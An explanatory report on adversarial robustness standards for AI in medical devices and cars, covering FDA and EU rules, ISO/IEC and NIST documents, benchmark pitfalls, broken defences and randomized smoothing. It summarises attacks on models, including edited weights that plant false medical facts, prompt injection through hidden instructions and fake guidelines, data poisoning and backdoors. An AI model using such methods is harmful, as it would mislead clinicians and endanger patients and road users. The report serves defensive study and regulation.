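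An attacker can also corrupt a language model before anyone uses it. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* showed that changing 1.1% of a model's weights can plant false medical facts, and confirmed the effect with 1,025 of them. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so a hospital that downloaded it could easily miss the change, just as it could miss poisoned training data.

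### What the experiments mean for authorised devices

None of these experiments tested a device that the FDA had authorised. The agency's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). No device on the list uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the FDA "does not appear to have authorized" a generative AI device.

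Prompt injection works on models that follow instructions in text, so the recent experiments are weak evidence about the devices on this list. The older attacks on images and ECGs are more relevant, since most of the authorised devices are in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

Even so, an attack that works on a research model may not work on a commercial product. Published attacks on traffic signs mostly failed when Ningfei Wang's team tried them on real cars. An attacker may also have trouble sending test images to a hospital's device, or may not know how the software crops and rescales images before analysing them. But a car has some protection because its camera captures the same sign many times as the car approaches, while a medical model may analyse an X-ray only once, so one successful alteration could be enough.

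The FDA's public records do not settle whether makers test their devices against adversarial attacks. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions but leaves out most of the information that makers submit, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* also depends partly on what makers choose to disclose. On an earlier version of the list, the agency encouraged makers to add information to their public summaries so that it could identify AI devices more easily. If a summary does not mention adversarial tests, the maker may have run none or may have reported them only to the FDA, so a hospital that wants to know has to ask the maker.

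Most devices on the list reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, which is for moderate-risk products. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its intended use, technology and performance. This comparison is not designed to find weaknesses that both devices share. If the older device never underwent adversarial testing, the newer one can qualify without it too.

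The standards gap for these devices is therefore long-standing. The FDA authorised the first device on its list in 1995, and Finlayson and Kohane published their attacks in 2018. The list grew by 163 entries between the 2025 and 2026 updates, by which time makers had known of the problem for at least seven years.

### What US law requires

In 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to a "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Many AI-enabled devices meet this definition, according to the Congressional Research Service. When makers apply to sell one, they must

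- submit a plan to find and fix security weaknesses after the device goes on sale
- have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure
- provide a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components.

These duties are binding but general. For example, the list of components would help a hospital find out whether a device contains a faulty software library, but it need not reveal whether someone poisoned the data used to train a model.

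FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in final form on 3 February, explains how makers can meet these duties. The new version made only minor changes, mainly to match updated quality management rules, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The document is advisory, so a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. It applies to all devices with software, including those that cannot connect to the internet.

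The FDA recommends that makers write a threat model for the whole system around a device, and that they assume hospital networks are hostile and an attacker can alter data in transit. Such a threat model would cover the attack on surgical video, in which someone inserts text into the video between the camera and the model. A digital signature would let the receiving software detect the change, but it would not stop the clinic with the altered photograph, because the clinic could alter the photograph before signing the file.

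The recommended tests include several kinds of deliberate attack. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the product, and their report should state how independent they were, what they tested, how long they took and what they found. Makers should also test how the product handles misuse and malformed or unexpected inputs. The FDA lists robustness and fuzz testing in this category. Fuzz testing feeds a program large amounts of faulty or random data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. But an adversarial scan is a valid file that the software would process normally, so a device could pass all the usual security tests and still misread the scan.

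Device makers choose their own criteria for acceptable cybersecurity risk and submit them to the FDA with the test results. The agency advises them to judge how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, because past incidents are a poor guide to the probability of an attack. This makes sense for adversarial examples, since an attacker who finds a pattern that works can reuse it. The FDA also asks makers to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once, which is a concern for AI because hospitals using the same version of a model share its weaknesses.

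Test results for a device may no longer hold after it is updated. Makers can agree planned changes with the FDA in advance and then make them without a new application. For an AI device, these changes can include retraining the model, which may remove some weaknesses and create others. A maker could include an adversarial test in the plan and repeat it after every update. The FDA already recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals, such as once a year, after a device goes on sale.

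### Advice on attacks against AI

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices. In it, the agency asks makers of cyber devices to address seven risks in their applications, which the law firm Faegre Drinker summarises as data poisoning, theft or reconstruction of the model, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. Finlayson and Han carried out evasion attacks. Overfitting, bias and drift can occur without an attacker.

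The FDA's draft lists evasion under cybersecurity, so a device maker would find it hard to argue that an altered scan is not a cyber threat. The UN's cybersecurity rules leave it unclear whether an altered road sign counts as one.

The draft also suggests countermeasures such as adversarial training, checks on training data and continuous monitoring of the model's performance, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. Adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate errors in the experiment on handwritten digits, so a maker cannot show that a device is robust enough just by reporting that it used this method.

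The FDA has been slow to finish this guidance, which will still be advice when it is final. For fiscal 2026, the agency put the final version on its "B-list", for documents it will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. If the FDA publishes it at the end of that year, the draft will have taken more than two and a half years to become final.

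The draft may already be affecting applications. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device makers, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning. Some concern products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm gives no figures and stands to gain when clients need help with such questions, but it sees correspondence that the public does not.

Makers can find more detail in CR515, a 2025 document on the security of machine-learning devices from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. It describes 15 types of threat, including adversarial evasion, poisoned models and compromised software from suppliers. Alyx Arnett reported in the trade magazine *24x7* that the FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised consensus standards, effective 19 February 2026. Arnett suggests that hospitals could ask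 suppliers about it before buying.

CR515 is a consensus report rather than a standard in the usual sense, although it appears on the FDA's list of standards. AAMI (2026) explains that its committee chose this form because a standard would have taken longer. The report belongs near the bottom of the ranking that runs from law down to guidance. The committee's choice gave makers a list of threats quickly, but the list does not specify how many altered scans to test or how many errors to accept.

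Of the four elements of a usable robustness standard, the FDA's system is strongest on the threat model and on having someone to check. Its reviewers examine the evidence before a device goes on sale and can ask for more. The test method is incomplete because the FDA names types of test but not the attacks to run on an AI model. The maker sets the pass mark. Two companies with similar devices could therefore choose different attacks and pass marks, and the public would probably see neither.

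### European rules and IEC 81001-5-1

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. They must also specify the security measures the software needs to run as intended. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is checked for compliance before it goes on sale by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU country.

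The regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples. But what counts as "state of the art" changes over time, so a notified body could expect adversarial tests once they become normal practice, even if the law stays the same. Until then, a maker can reply that no agreed test exists. The AI Act adds an explicit robustness requirement, although the EU has postponed it for AI in regulated products.

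The European and American systems are similarly weak on the test method and the pass mark. The FDA's advice is more specific about which security tests to run and, in the draft, which attacks on AI to consider. Practice is more likely to vary in Europe, where several notified bodies do the work that a single agency does in the United States.

Makers in the United States and Europe can use IEC 81001-5-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard on security activities for health software. It covers the maker's process from design to maintenance but does not set a level of performance for an AI model. The FDA includes it among the standards that "may partially meet" its advice on security testing. A maker whose threat model left out adversarial scans could follow the standard carefully and never test one. In Europe, the standard would bring a presumption of conformity only if the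 Official Journal cited it for the Medical Device Regulation.

ISO's guidance on machine learning in medical devices does not fill this gap either. It helps manufacturers apply ISO 14971, the main standard for managing medical device risks, to problems such as biased data and information security, but ISO states that the guidance does not change the standard's requirements.

### Chatbots that no regulator has cleared

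The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends largely on the software's intended purpose. A company that sells a chatbot for general use can argue that it is not a device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. That argument would be much weaker if the company advertised the same chatbot as a tool for diagnosing cancer. The models in the three prompt injection experiments are general-purpose products, so the clearest recent evidence of vulnerability concerns software that the FDA may never review.

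Section 524B does not apply to such a chatbot, and the developer does not have to submit a threat model or test results to the FDA. The developer decides which attacks to test and which results are acceptable. A hospital can demand evidence in a contract, but a patient using a chatbot at home cannot.

Some software made specifically for clinicians is also exempt. Congress excluded certain decision-support programs from the definition of a device, on condition that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The professional is meant to notice mistakes, but this works less well against a deliberate attack. In some tests, Lee and colleagues supplied the models with invented guidelines and studies attributed to reputable sources. A doctor who reviewed the basis for the advice would have found what looked like good evidence, and would have had to look up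 the original sources to discover the fraud. Clinicians short of time may not do this, though they could be liable for the result.

The FDA is working on rules for generative AI that counts as a device. In March 2026, it gave "breakthrough" status to an app for patients from the company RecovryAI. This status speeds up development and review but does not permit the company to sell the product. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to evaluate such devices and received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

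One proposal in the paper is to assess an AI device somewhat like a trainee doctor, first with benchmarks and then in clinical use. A test of competence alone would not reveal the problem that Lee and colleagues found. The models they tested avoided the unsafe recommendation in 104 of 108 conversations without an attack, but in only six under attack. The FDA could include this comparison in its framework by requiring makers to repeat each benchmark with hidden instructions added. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI by September 2027, and the public would normally be able to comment before it became final.

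## Which robustness standards exist, and what do they demand?

GuardAI, an EU-funded research project on AI for drones, self-driving vehicles and mobile networks, searched for standards that would help it assess the robustness of such systems. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 734 published documents and 152 drafts from five committees. After screening titles and scopes, they kept 28 published documents as relevant. They chose only two, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, as directly applicable to the robustness of neural networks, and neither sets a pass mark.

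The number is small partly because the project searched only five committees, which write general standards on AI, information security and testing. It could not find documents from specialist committees, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. Of the 28 documents, thirteen are technical reports, which only provide information, and many of the others deal with data quality, encryption or vocabulary. The review places only four in its category for robustness.

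### Three ways to assess a neural network

ISO/IEC 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report on existing methods. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances" and sorts the methods into three groups.

- Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data. A tester might run a network on ordinary images and then on altered ones, and call it robust if its performance drops very little.
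- Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range.
- Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Other testers may be unable to reproduce the results because they are partly subjective.

The report also describes a typical assessment in six steps. The team sets its goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, the team returns to an earlier step and may plan new tests or change the metrics. This is sensible for developing a product, but an assessor who sees only the final round can't tell whether the maker improved the model or changed the measurements, so the records of earlier rounds are important.

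The report warns that tests are unlikely to cover enough inputs to guarantee anything about performance. It sets no pass mark because different organisations and situations need different goals.

### What a formal proof covers

The second part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard that sets requirements and explains how to use formal methods on neural networks. Mavroyiannos and colleagues say it also specifies tests against adversarial attacks, but that description is broader than the standard's own scope.

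The user describes the network and the required property mathematically, and uses a suitable tool to check whether the network has that property. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For adversarial robustness, the most relevant property is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes.

The linear model with 150,528 inputs and an average weight of 0.001 is a simple case. It gave a picture a score of 1.0 for "stop sign". If the attacker may change each value by up to 1/255, the score can fall by at most

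1/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 0.59

The lowest possible score is therefore 0.41, which is still positive, so no attack within the budget can change the answer. With a budget of 2/255, the altered picture from the earlier attack is a counterexample because it scored −0.18. The user can also ask for the largest change that the model withstands, which here is 1.0 / (0.001 × 150,528), or about 0.0066 (1.7/255).

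Nobody could establish this by trying every picture. If each value can change by at most 1/255, it can stay the same or move one step up or down. That allows 3^150,528 pictures, a number with nearly 72,000 digits.

Proofs are much harder for deep networks. Some tools compute an exact answer, which can take too long for a large network. Others use abstract interpretation, which follows ranges of possible values through the network and is faster but less precise. Suppose two values inside a network are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the two ranges will calculate that it could be anything from −1 to 1. If a difference of −1 would change the network's answer, the tool can't prove stability, even though it hasn't found a real counterexample. The result is inconclusive, so a maker can't present it as evidence of robustness, although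 it isn't evidence of a weakness.

Most proofs are also local: they cover one input and the changes around it. One of the standard's examples is a picture of a car and every version of it rotated by up to 5 degrees. The proof for the stop sign would not extend to another picture with a score of 0.5, where a change of 1/255 could overturn the result. A global proof covers all possible inputs. It is easier to define when each input value has a meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions, than when each value is the brightness of a pixel.

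Successful local proofs show that no change within the stated budget alters the output for the pictures tested. They do not show that the output is correct, since a network that labels every picture a stop sign would also pass. The proofs also do not cover a sticker that changes a few pixels by far more than the budget, or a patch that activates a backdoor from poisoned training data.

The standard requires users to state the range of inputs and the property they expect, but it does not set the size of the range or the number of pictures for which the proof must succeed. Two makers with the same model could choose range sizes of 1/255 and 2/255, and one could report a proof and the other a counterexample, although both had followed the standard. The standard does require that models be compared on the same task, range of inputs and objective. A buyer could ask competing suppliers to meet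 these conditions so that their results are comparable.

### The draft on statistical tests

A draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), would add rules for statistical methods. ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026. The draft would require a maker to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. In one of the methods, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold when conditions change.

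A small drop in accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an attack reduces one model's accuracy from 95% to 90% and another's from 60% to 58%. The second model would count as more robust because its accuracy fell less, although it makes about four times as many mistakes under attack. A pass mark based on the drop in accuracy would also need a minimum accuracy.

The draft also gives makers some freedom over when they set the threshold. A maker that has not chosen one at the start can do so during development, after measuring the model's baseline performance. This makes it easier to choose a target the model already meets.

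The draft's section on measuring adversarial robustness is one short paragraph. It suggests fixing the maximum change to each input and measuring how often the model then gives a wrong answer. It mentions several ways to create the changes, including the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues and projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps and usually finds more errors. The draft does not say how large the changes should be, how many errors are acceptable or which method to use, so a maker could get a better result by choosing a weaker one.

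Other parts of the draft are more demanding. Makers would have to test meaningful combinations of disturbances and repeat the assessment while the system is in use, more often where the risk is higher. The draft also recommends retesting after a maker adapts a model to different hardware, because a change in numerical precision can affect the model's robustness. This matters for cars and medical devices, which often run a model on a different chip from the one used to train it.

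### Lists of attacks and security requirements

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not set a level of robustness that a system must reach, but a maker can use its categories to write a threat model, and a buyer can use them to check the threat model for gaps.

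On 14 October 2026, ISO and IEC published their own document on attacks on AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, titled *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). Work on it began in 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a summary by the consultancy ISO27001security. The document covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including evasion, poisoning and prompt injection. It gives about a page of advice on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and reduce it.

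Although ISO/IEC 27090 is an international standard, its stated aim is to give organisations information. It can help a company understand evasion attacks, but it doesn't set a result that the company's product must achieve. According to ISO27001security, it also focuses on attacks that concern the owner of the AI system, rather than users or third parties. A carmaker, for example, may worry as much about theft of its model as about a misread road sign, but the misread sign matters much more to a pedestrian.

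EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover them from design to end of life. Developers have to analyse threats and test their models for security before release, but the standard does not specify which adversarial attacks to run or set an acceptable error rate.

ETSI gives more detail on tests in a separate technical report, one of the 28 documents that GuardAI kept. According to Mavroyiannos and colleagues, the report covers how to generate test cases, how to decide whether a test has revealed a weakness, and when a tester has done enough to stop. A good adversarial test would need all three, especially the stopping rule, because a tester who stops too early may miss an attack that a persistent attacker would find.

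### Standards for testing and functional safety

In the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (November 2025) adapts an existing series of software testing standards to AI systems. Testers choose their techniques according to the risks they have identified. This lets them concentrate on what matters most for a product, but a team that has not listed deliberate attack as a risk may have no reason to test for it.

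A planned part on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, would be more useful for adversarial robustness. Work on this part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, began in April 2025, and its scope includes how to identify attack vectors and how to plan and carry out the exercise. It will give guidance for all kinds of AI systems, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for a particular product. Another part, on verification and validation, reached a second draft in 2026, according to the ANSI webstore.

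The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series addresses functional safety, which concerns whether a safety function, such as an emergency stop, works when needed. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system's mistakes, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. According to DIN, the German standards body, the series is meant to be used together with existing functional safety standards.

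Conventional safety functions could help protect against adversarial attacks. Suppose a factory robot uses an AI camera to avoid people, and a separate light barrier stops the robot when anyone comes too close. The light barrier still works if an attacker fools the camera, so the system can be reasonably safe even if the model is not robust. A car has fewer such options, because a simple sensor can detect an obstacle but can't read a STOP sign.

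Deliberate attacks are a minor part of the 22440 project. According to BSI, its scope covers only "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety. GuardAI shortlisted part 1 as one of four drafts it hoped to influence, and proposed to contribute examples of possible attacks and defences from its own experiments.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the 22440 and 42119 series as under development, although part 2 of 42119 is available. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a collection of examples, ended in April. The European drafts prEN 18229 and prEN 18282, which are meant to support the AI Act, were also unfinished in July.

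### Certified companies and untested models

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is for companies that want to show they manage AI responsibly. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records an organisation uses to control its work on AI. An independent body can audit and certify the organisation. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for these certification bodies.

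The certificate covers the management system, so a company can earn it without testing its model against attacks. For example, a company that makes software for reading X-rays might rate deliberate attacks as unlikely in its risk assessment because hospitals keep their networks private. Its engineers run the tests its procedures require, which cover accuracy and image noise. The auditor confirms that the company assessed its risks, followed its procedures, kept records and corrected the problems it found. The company then receives its certificate, even though nobody has tested the model on an adversarial scan.

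An auditor could challenge a company's view that attacks are unlikely, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no adversarial test that the model must pass. The certificate would be more informative if the company's own procedures required such a test before every release, because the auditor could then discover whether engineers had skipped it. A buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether the company has this requirement, and would have to ask for the test results.

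The table compares the documents on the four elements of a usable robustness standard.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Threat model | Test method | Pass mark | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Technical report | None set | Overview of methods | None | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International standard | User sets the range of changes | Formal proof | User decides | Not specified |
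| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Maker chooses the disturbances | Statistical tests | Maker decides | Not specified |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Guidance | Detailed list of attacks | None set | None | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | International standard giving guidance | List of attacks | Advice on detection | None | Not specified |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard | Developer analyses threats | Tests required, attacks not specified | None | Not specified |
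| ISO/IEC 42119 | Part 2 published, others in draft | Depends on the risks identified | General test processes | None | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | General remarks on security | Methods for functional safety | None in its stated scope | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard | Company assesses its own risks | Company decides | Company decides | Certification body, for the management system only |

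A careful maker could combine several of these documents, taking its list of attacks from NIST, proving stability with ISO/IEC 24029-2 and having its procedures certified under ISO/IEC 42001. This would produce much better evidence than any one document alone, but the maker would still have to decide for itself how much robustness is enough.

### 136 concerns in three AI frameworks

Many organisations also rely on broader AI frameworks for security advice. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines three of them: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a European checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers checked the documents line by line for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written, and found 136 concerns.

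NIST's framework accounted for 78 of the concerns, the ICO toolkit for 30 and ALTAI for 28. The researchers largely agreed on what counted as a concern, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two ratings. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection, mainly of the most serious concerns. A concern passed if at least three of them had seen the problem in practice or thought it plausible.

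The total is not a good measure of how the frameworks compare. A longer, more detailed document gives researchers more to object to, and none of the three is a technical security standard. The ratings depend on judgement, and the experts did not check every concern. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have missed some problems and that they studied each framework in isolation, whereas a company would normally have other security measures.

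The paper's percentages are less reliable still. It reports that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks "unaddressed", but a later section gives 56.41% for the same measure. The paper's count of serious concerns, 49 out of 78, works out at 63%. The measure is also misnamed, because the formula calculates the share of concerns that the researchers rated as high or extremely high risk, which does not show whether an organisation using the framework would address them.

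The paper is more useful on the causes of the problems. About two-thirds of the 136 concerns involved either processes that the frameworks did not define well enough (60) or ambiguous wording (33). For example, the NIST material uses the phrase "acceptable limits" without defining it, so two developers could set very different limits for the same system and both believe they had followed the advice.

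## Why is a robustness requirement hard to write?

Phrases such as "acceptable limits" stay vague partly because it is hard to set a meaningful numerical limit for performance against a determined attacker. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide which attackers it covers. A system that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one, and training a model to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Mathematical guarantees avoid some of these problems, but for large image models they cover only small changes to the input.

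### Choosing the attacker

In the stop sign example, the attacker could change each value in the picture by a small amount. A standard could instead limit the attacker using other measures of the change's size, called norms.

| Norm | What it limits |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any single value |
| ℓ2 | The overall size of the change: square every change, add the squares and take the square root |
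| ℓ1 | The sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs |
| ℓ0 | The number of values changed |

A sticker changes a few pixel values a lot, so it is a small attack under ℓ0, which counts the changed values, and a large one under ℓ∞, which measures the biggest change to any value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can resist faint changes across the whole picture and be much weaker against changes to a few values, and that the available benchmarks don't test for this weakness. A carmaker's camera model could therefore do well on the usual tests and still be fooled by a sticker.

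The size of the budget also affects how models rank. Researchers often compare models on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses one fixed budget for each test. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, nearly every model changed places. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, 17 models moved at least five places under ℓ2. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, all ten models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. If a hospital bought the highest-ranked model, the choice of budget could decide which supplier won the contract.

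The same researchers propose measuring accuracy over a range of budgets and scoring each model by its distance from the best results in the group. This avoids having to pick an arbitrary budget when comparing models. It works less well as a pass mark, because a weak model can score highly if the others are weak too.

A pass mark based on average robustness across several types of attack can also overstate the protection, because an attacker who can choose will use the most effective type. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between leading models' average robustness and their robustness to the most effective type of attack.

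A regulator might try to avoid choosing a budget by requiring the system to do as well as a careful person, as the guidance for the UN's driving rules does. But passing a test with a fixed budget is weak evidence of human-like vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four models trained to resist changes of 4/255 and generated 1,008 pictures that two of the models labeled differently, for example as a lion and a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

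Seventeen robust models that had no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The results for the four models used to make the pictures are less informative. Each agreed with people about half the time on the pictures designed to divide it from another model, but the two models always gave opposite answers, so one of them had to match each person's choice. The pictures were unusual, so these figures don't show how often a car's vision model would disagree with its driver.

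### Defences that passed their own tests

Many attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a tiny change in each input value. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail, but the model may be as vulnerable as before.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven depended on this effect. Some cleaned the picture first, using a step for which nobody could calculate a gradient. Because the cleaned picture looked much like the original, the researchers calculated the gradient as if the step had changed nothing, and this approximation was good enough for an attack. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's inventors had set for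 the attacker.

The same paper lists signs of a faulty test. A larger budget should make an attack succeed more often, and an unlimited budget should make it succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. If the results don't follow this pattern, the attack is probably too weak. A standard could require these checks, which add little work.

The problem continued after this warning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly showed that most papers proposing defences were incorrect. By then, many researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke thirteen published defences whose creators had attempted such tests.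 No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks have to be tailored to each defence.

A more recent case is diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to remove an attacker's changes before the picture reaches the model. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that this defense's apparent robustness collapsed once they calculated the gradients correctly and repeated the random steps often enough.

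These failures create a dilemma for standards writers. A repeatable test requires a fixed set of attacks, but the most revealing attacks depend on the defence and on the tester's skill. RobustBench states that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition". It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and invites outside researchers to submit better ones.

Fixed tests are still useful. Tests with AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models found lower accuracy under attack than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Scionis and colleagues have since built sets of attacks that match or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 models they tested. With these sets, the tester can decide in advance how many times to query the model. A standard could specify that number, so that a good score would at least reflect a known amount of effort by the attacker.

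A standard could also combine the two approaches. Testers would first run a fixed set of attacks on every product, and an independent team would then have a stated number of days to design its own attacks. The second part would be less repeatable, because two teams might reach different results, but it would be closer to what a real attacker does.

### Current scores and what they cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table shows the most robust model in each test next to the best ordinary model.

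| Test | Budget | Robust model, no attack | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest model in the collection dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. The scores under attack come from AutoAttack, and a stronger attack could lower them.

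Even the best ImageNet model gets nearly four in ten pictures wrong when an attacker alters them in ways that most people would hardly notice. A car wouldn't necessarily misread four in ten STOP signs, because ImageNet includes many similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and confusing two of them counts as an error. A system with a few very different categories might do much better, but its maker would have to test it on its actual task to find out.

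The table also overstates the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a different design or more training data. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinary models of the same design. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate when nobody was attacking them. The largest gap was 20.5 points, while one robust model was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Many of the ordinary models were trained with an older recipe, so the loss may be somewhat larger than these figures.

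Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. The robust ImageNet models got 46.7% of pictures right under attack on average. Suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, and that a share q of all pictures is under attack. The two kinds of model make equally many errors when

(1 − q) × 8.5 = q × 46.7

which gives a q of about 15%. If attacks are rarer than that, the robust model makes more errors overall. But an attacker can choose the moment when an error does most damage. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the robust model is the better choice once about one picture in 550 is under attack.

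Nobody knows the real attack rate for cars or scanners, so a regulator can't settle the question with this formula. A strict robustness requirement could even lead to more deaths if attacks are very rare and the loss of accuracy makes a device miss more tumours. A standard would therefore need to set minimums for both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### A guarantee from random noise

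Certified robustness avoids the race between attackers and defenders because its guarantee covers every change within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. The best-known method for large image models is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how large a change a smoothed model can withstand.

The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and asks the model to classify them all. The most common answer wins. Suppose that a share pA of the noisy copies gets the winning answer and a share pB gets the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 size below R can then alter the result, where

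R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For a probability of 0.99 it gives 2.33, and for 0.01 it gives −2.33. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the guaranteed radius is

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

The guarantee works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new copies resemble the old ones. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst possible effect on the vote. In this example, a change of size 0.3 could reduce the winner's share from 99% to 87% at worst. At 0.58, the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

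A radius of 0.58 is small for a picture with 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can change each value by only about 0.4/255, less than half a step of brightness. The earlier attack on the stop sign changed every value by 2/255, which has an ℓ2 size of about 3.0 and is well outside the guarantee.

A sticker is much further outside. If it changes 1% of the values by 0.5 each, its size is

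√(1,505 × 0.5²) ≈ 19

or about 33 times the guaranteed radius. To cover it with the same vote, σ would have to be about 8.3. The noise would then be eight times as strong as the difference between black and white, and no model could recognise anything in the picture.

Even much smaller guarantees reduce accuracy. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. An answer counts as certified only if it is correct and no change within the radius can alter it.

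| Radius (ℓ2) | Correct and certified | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

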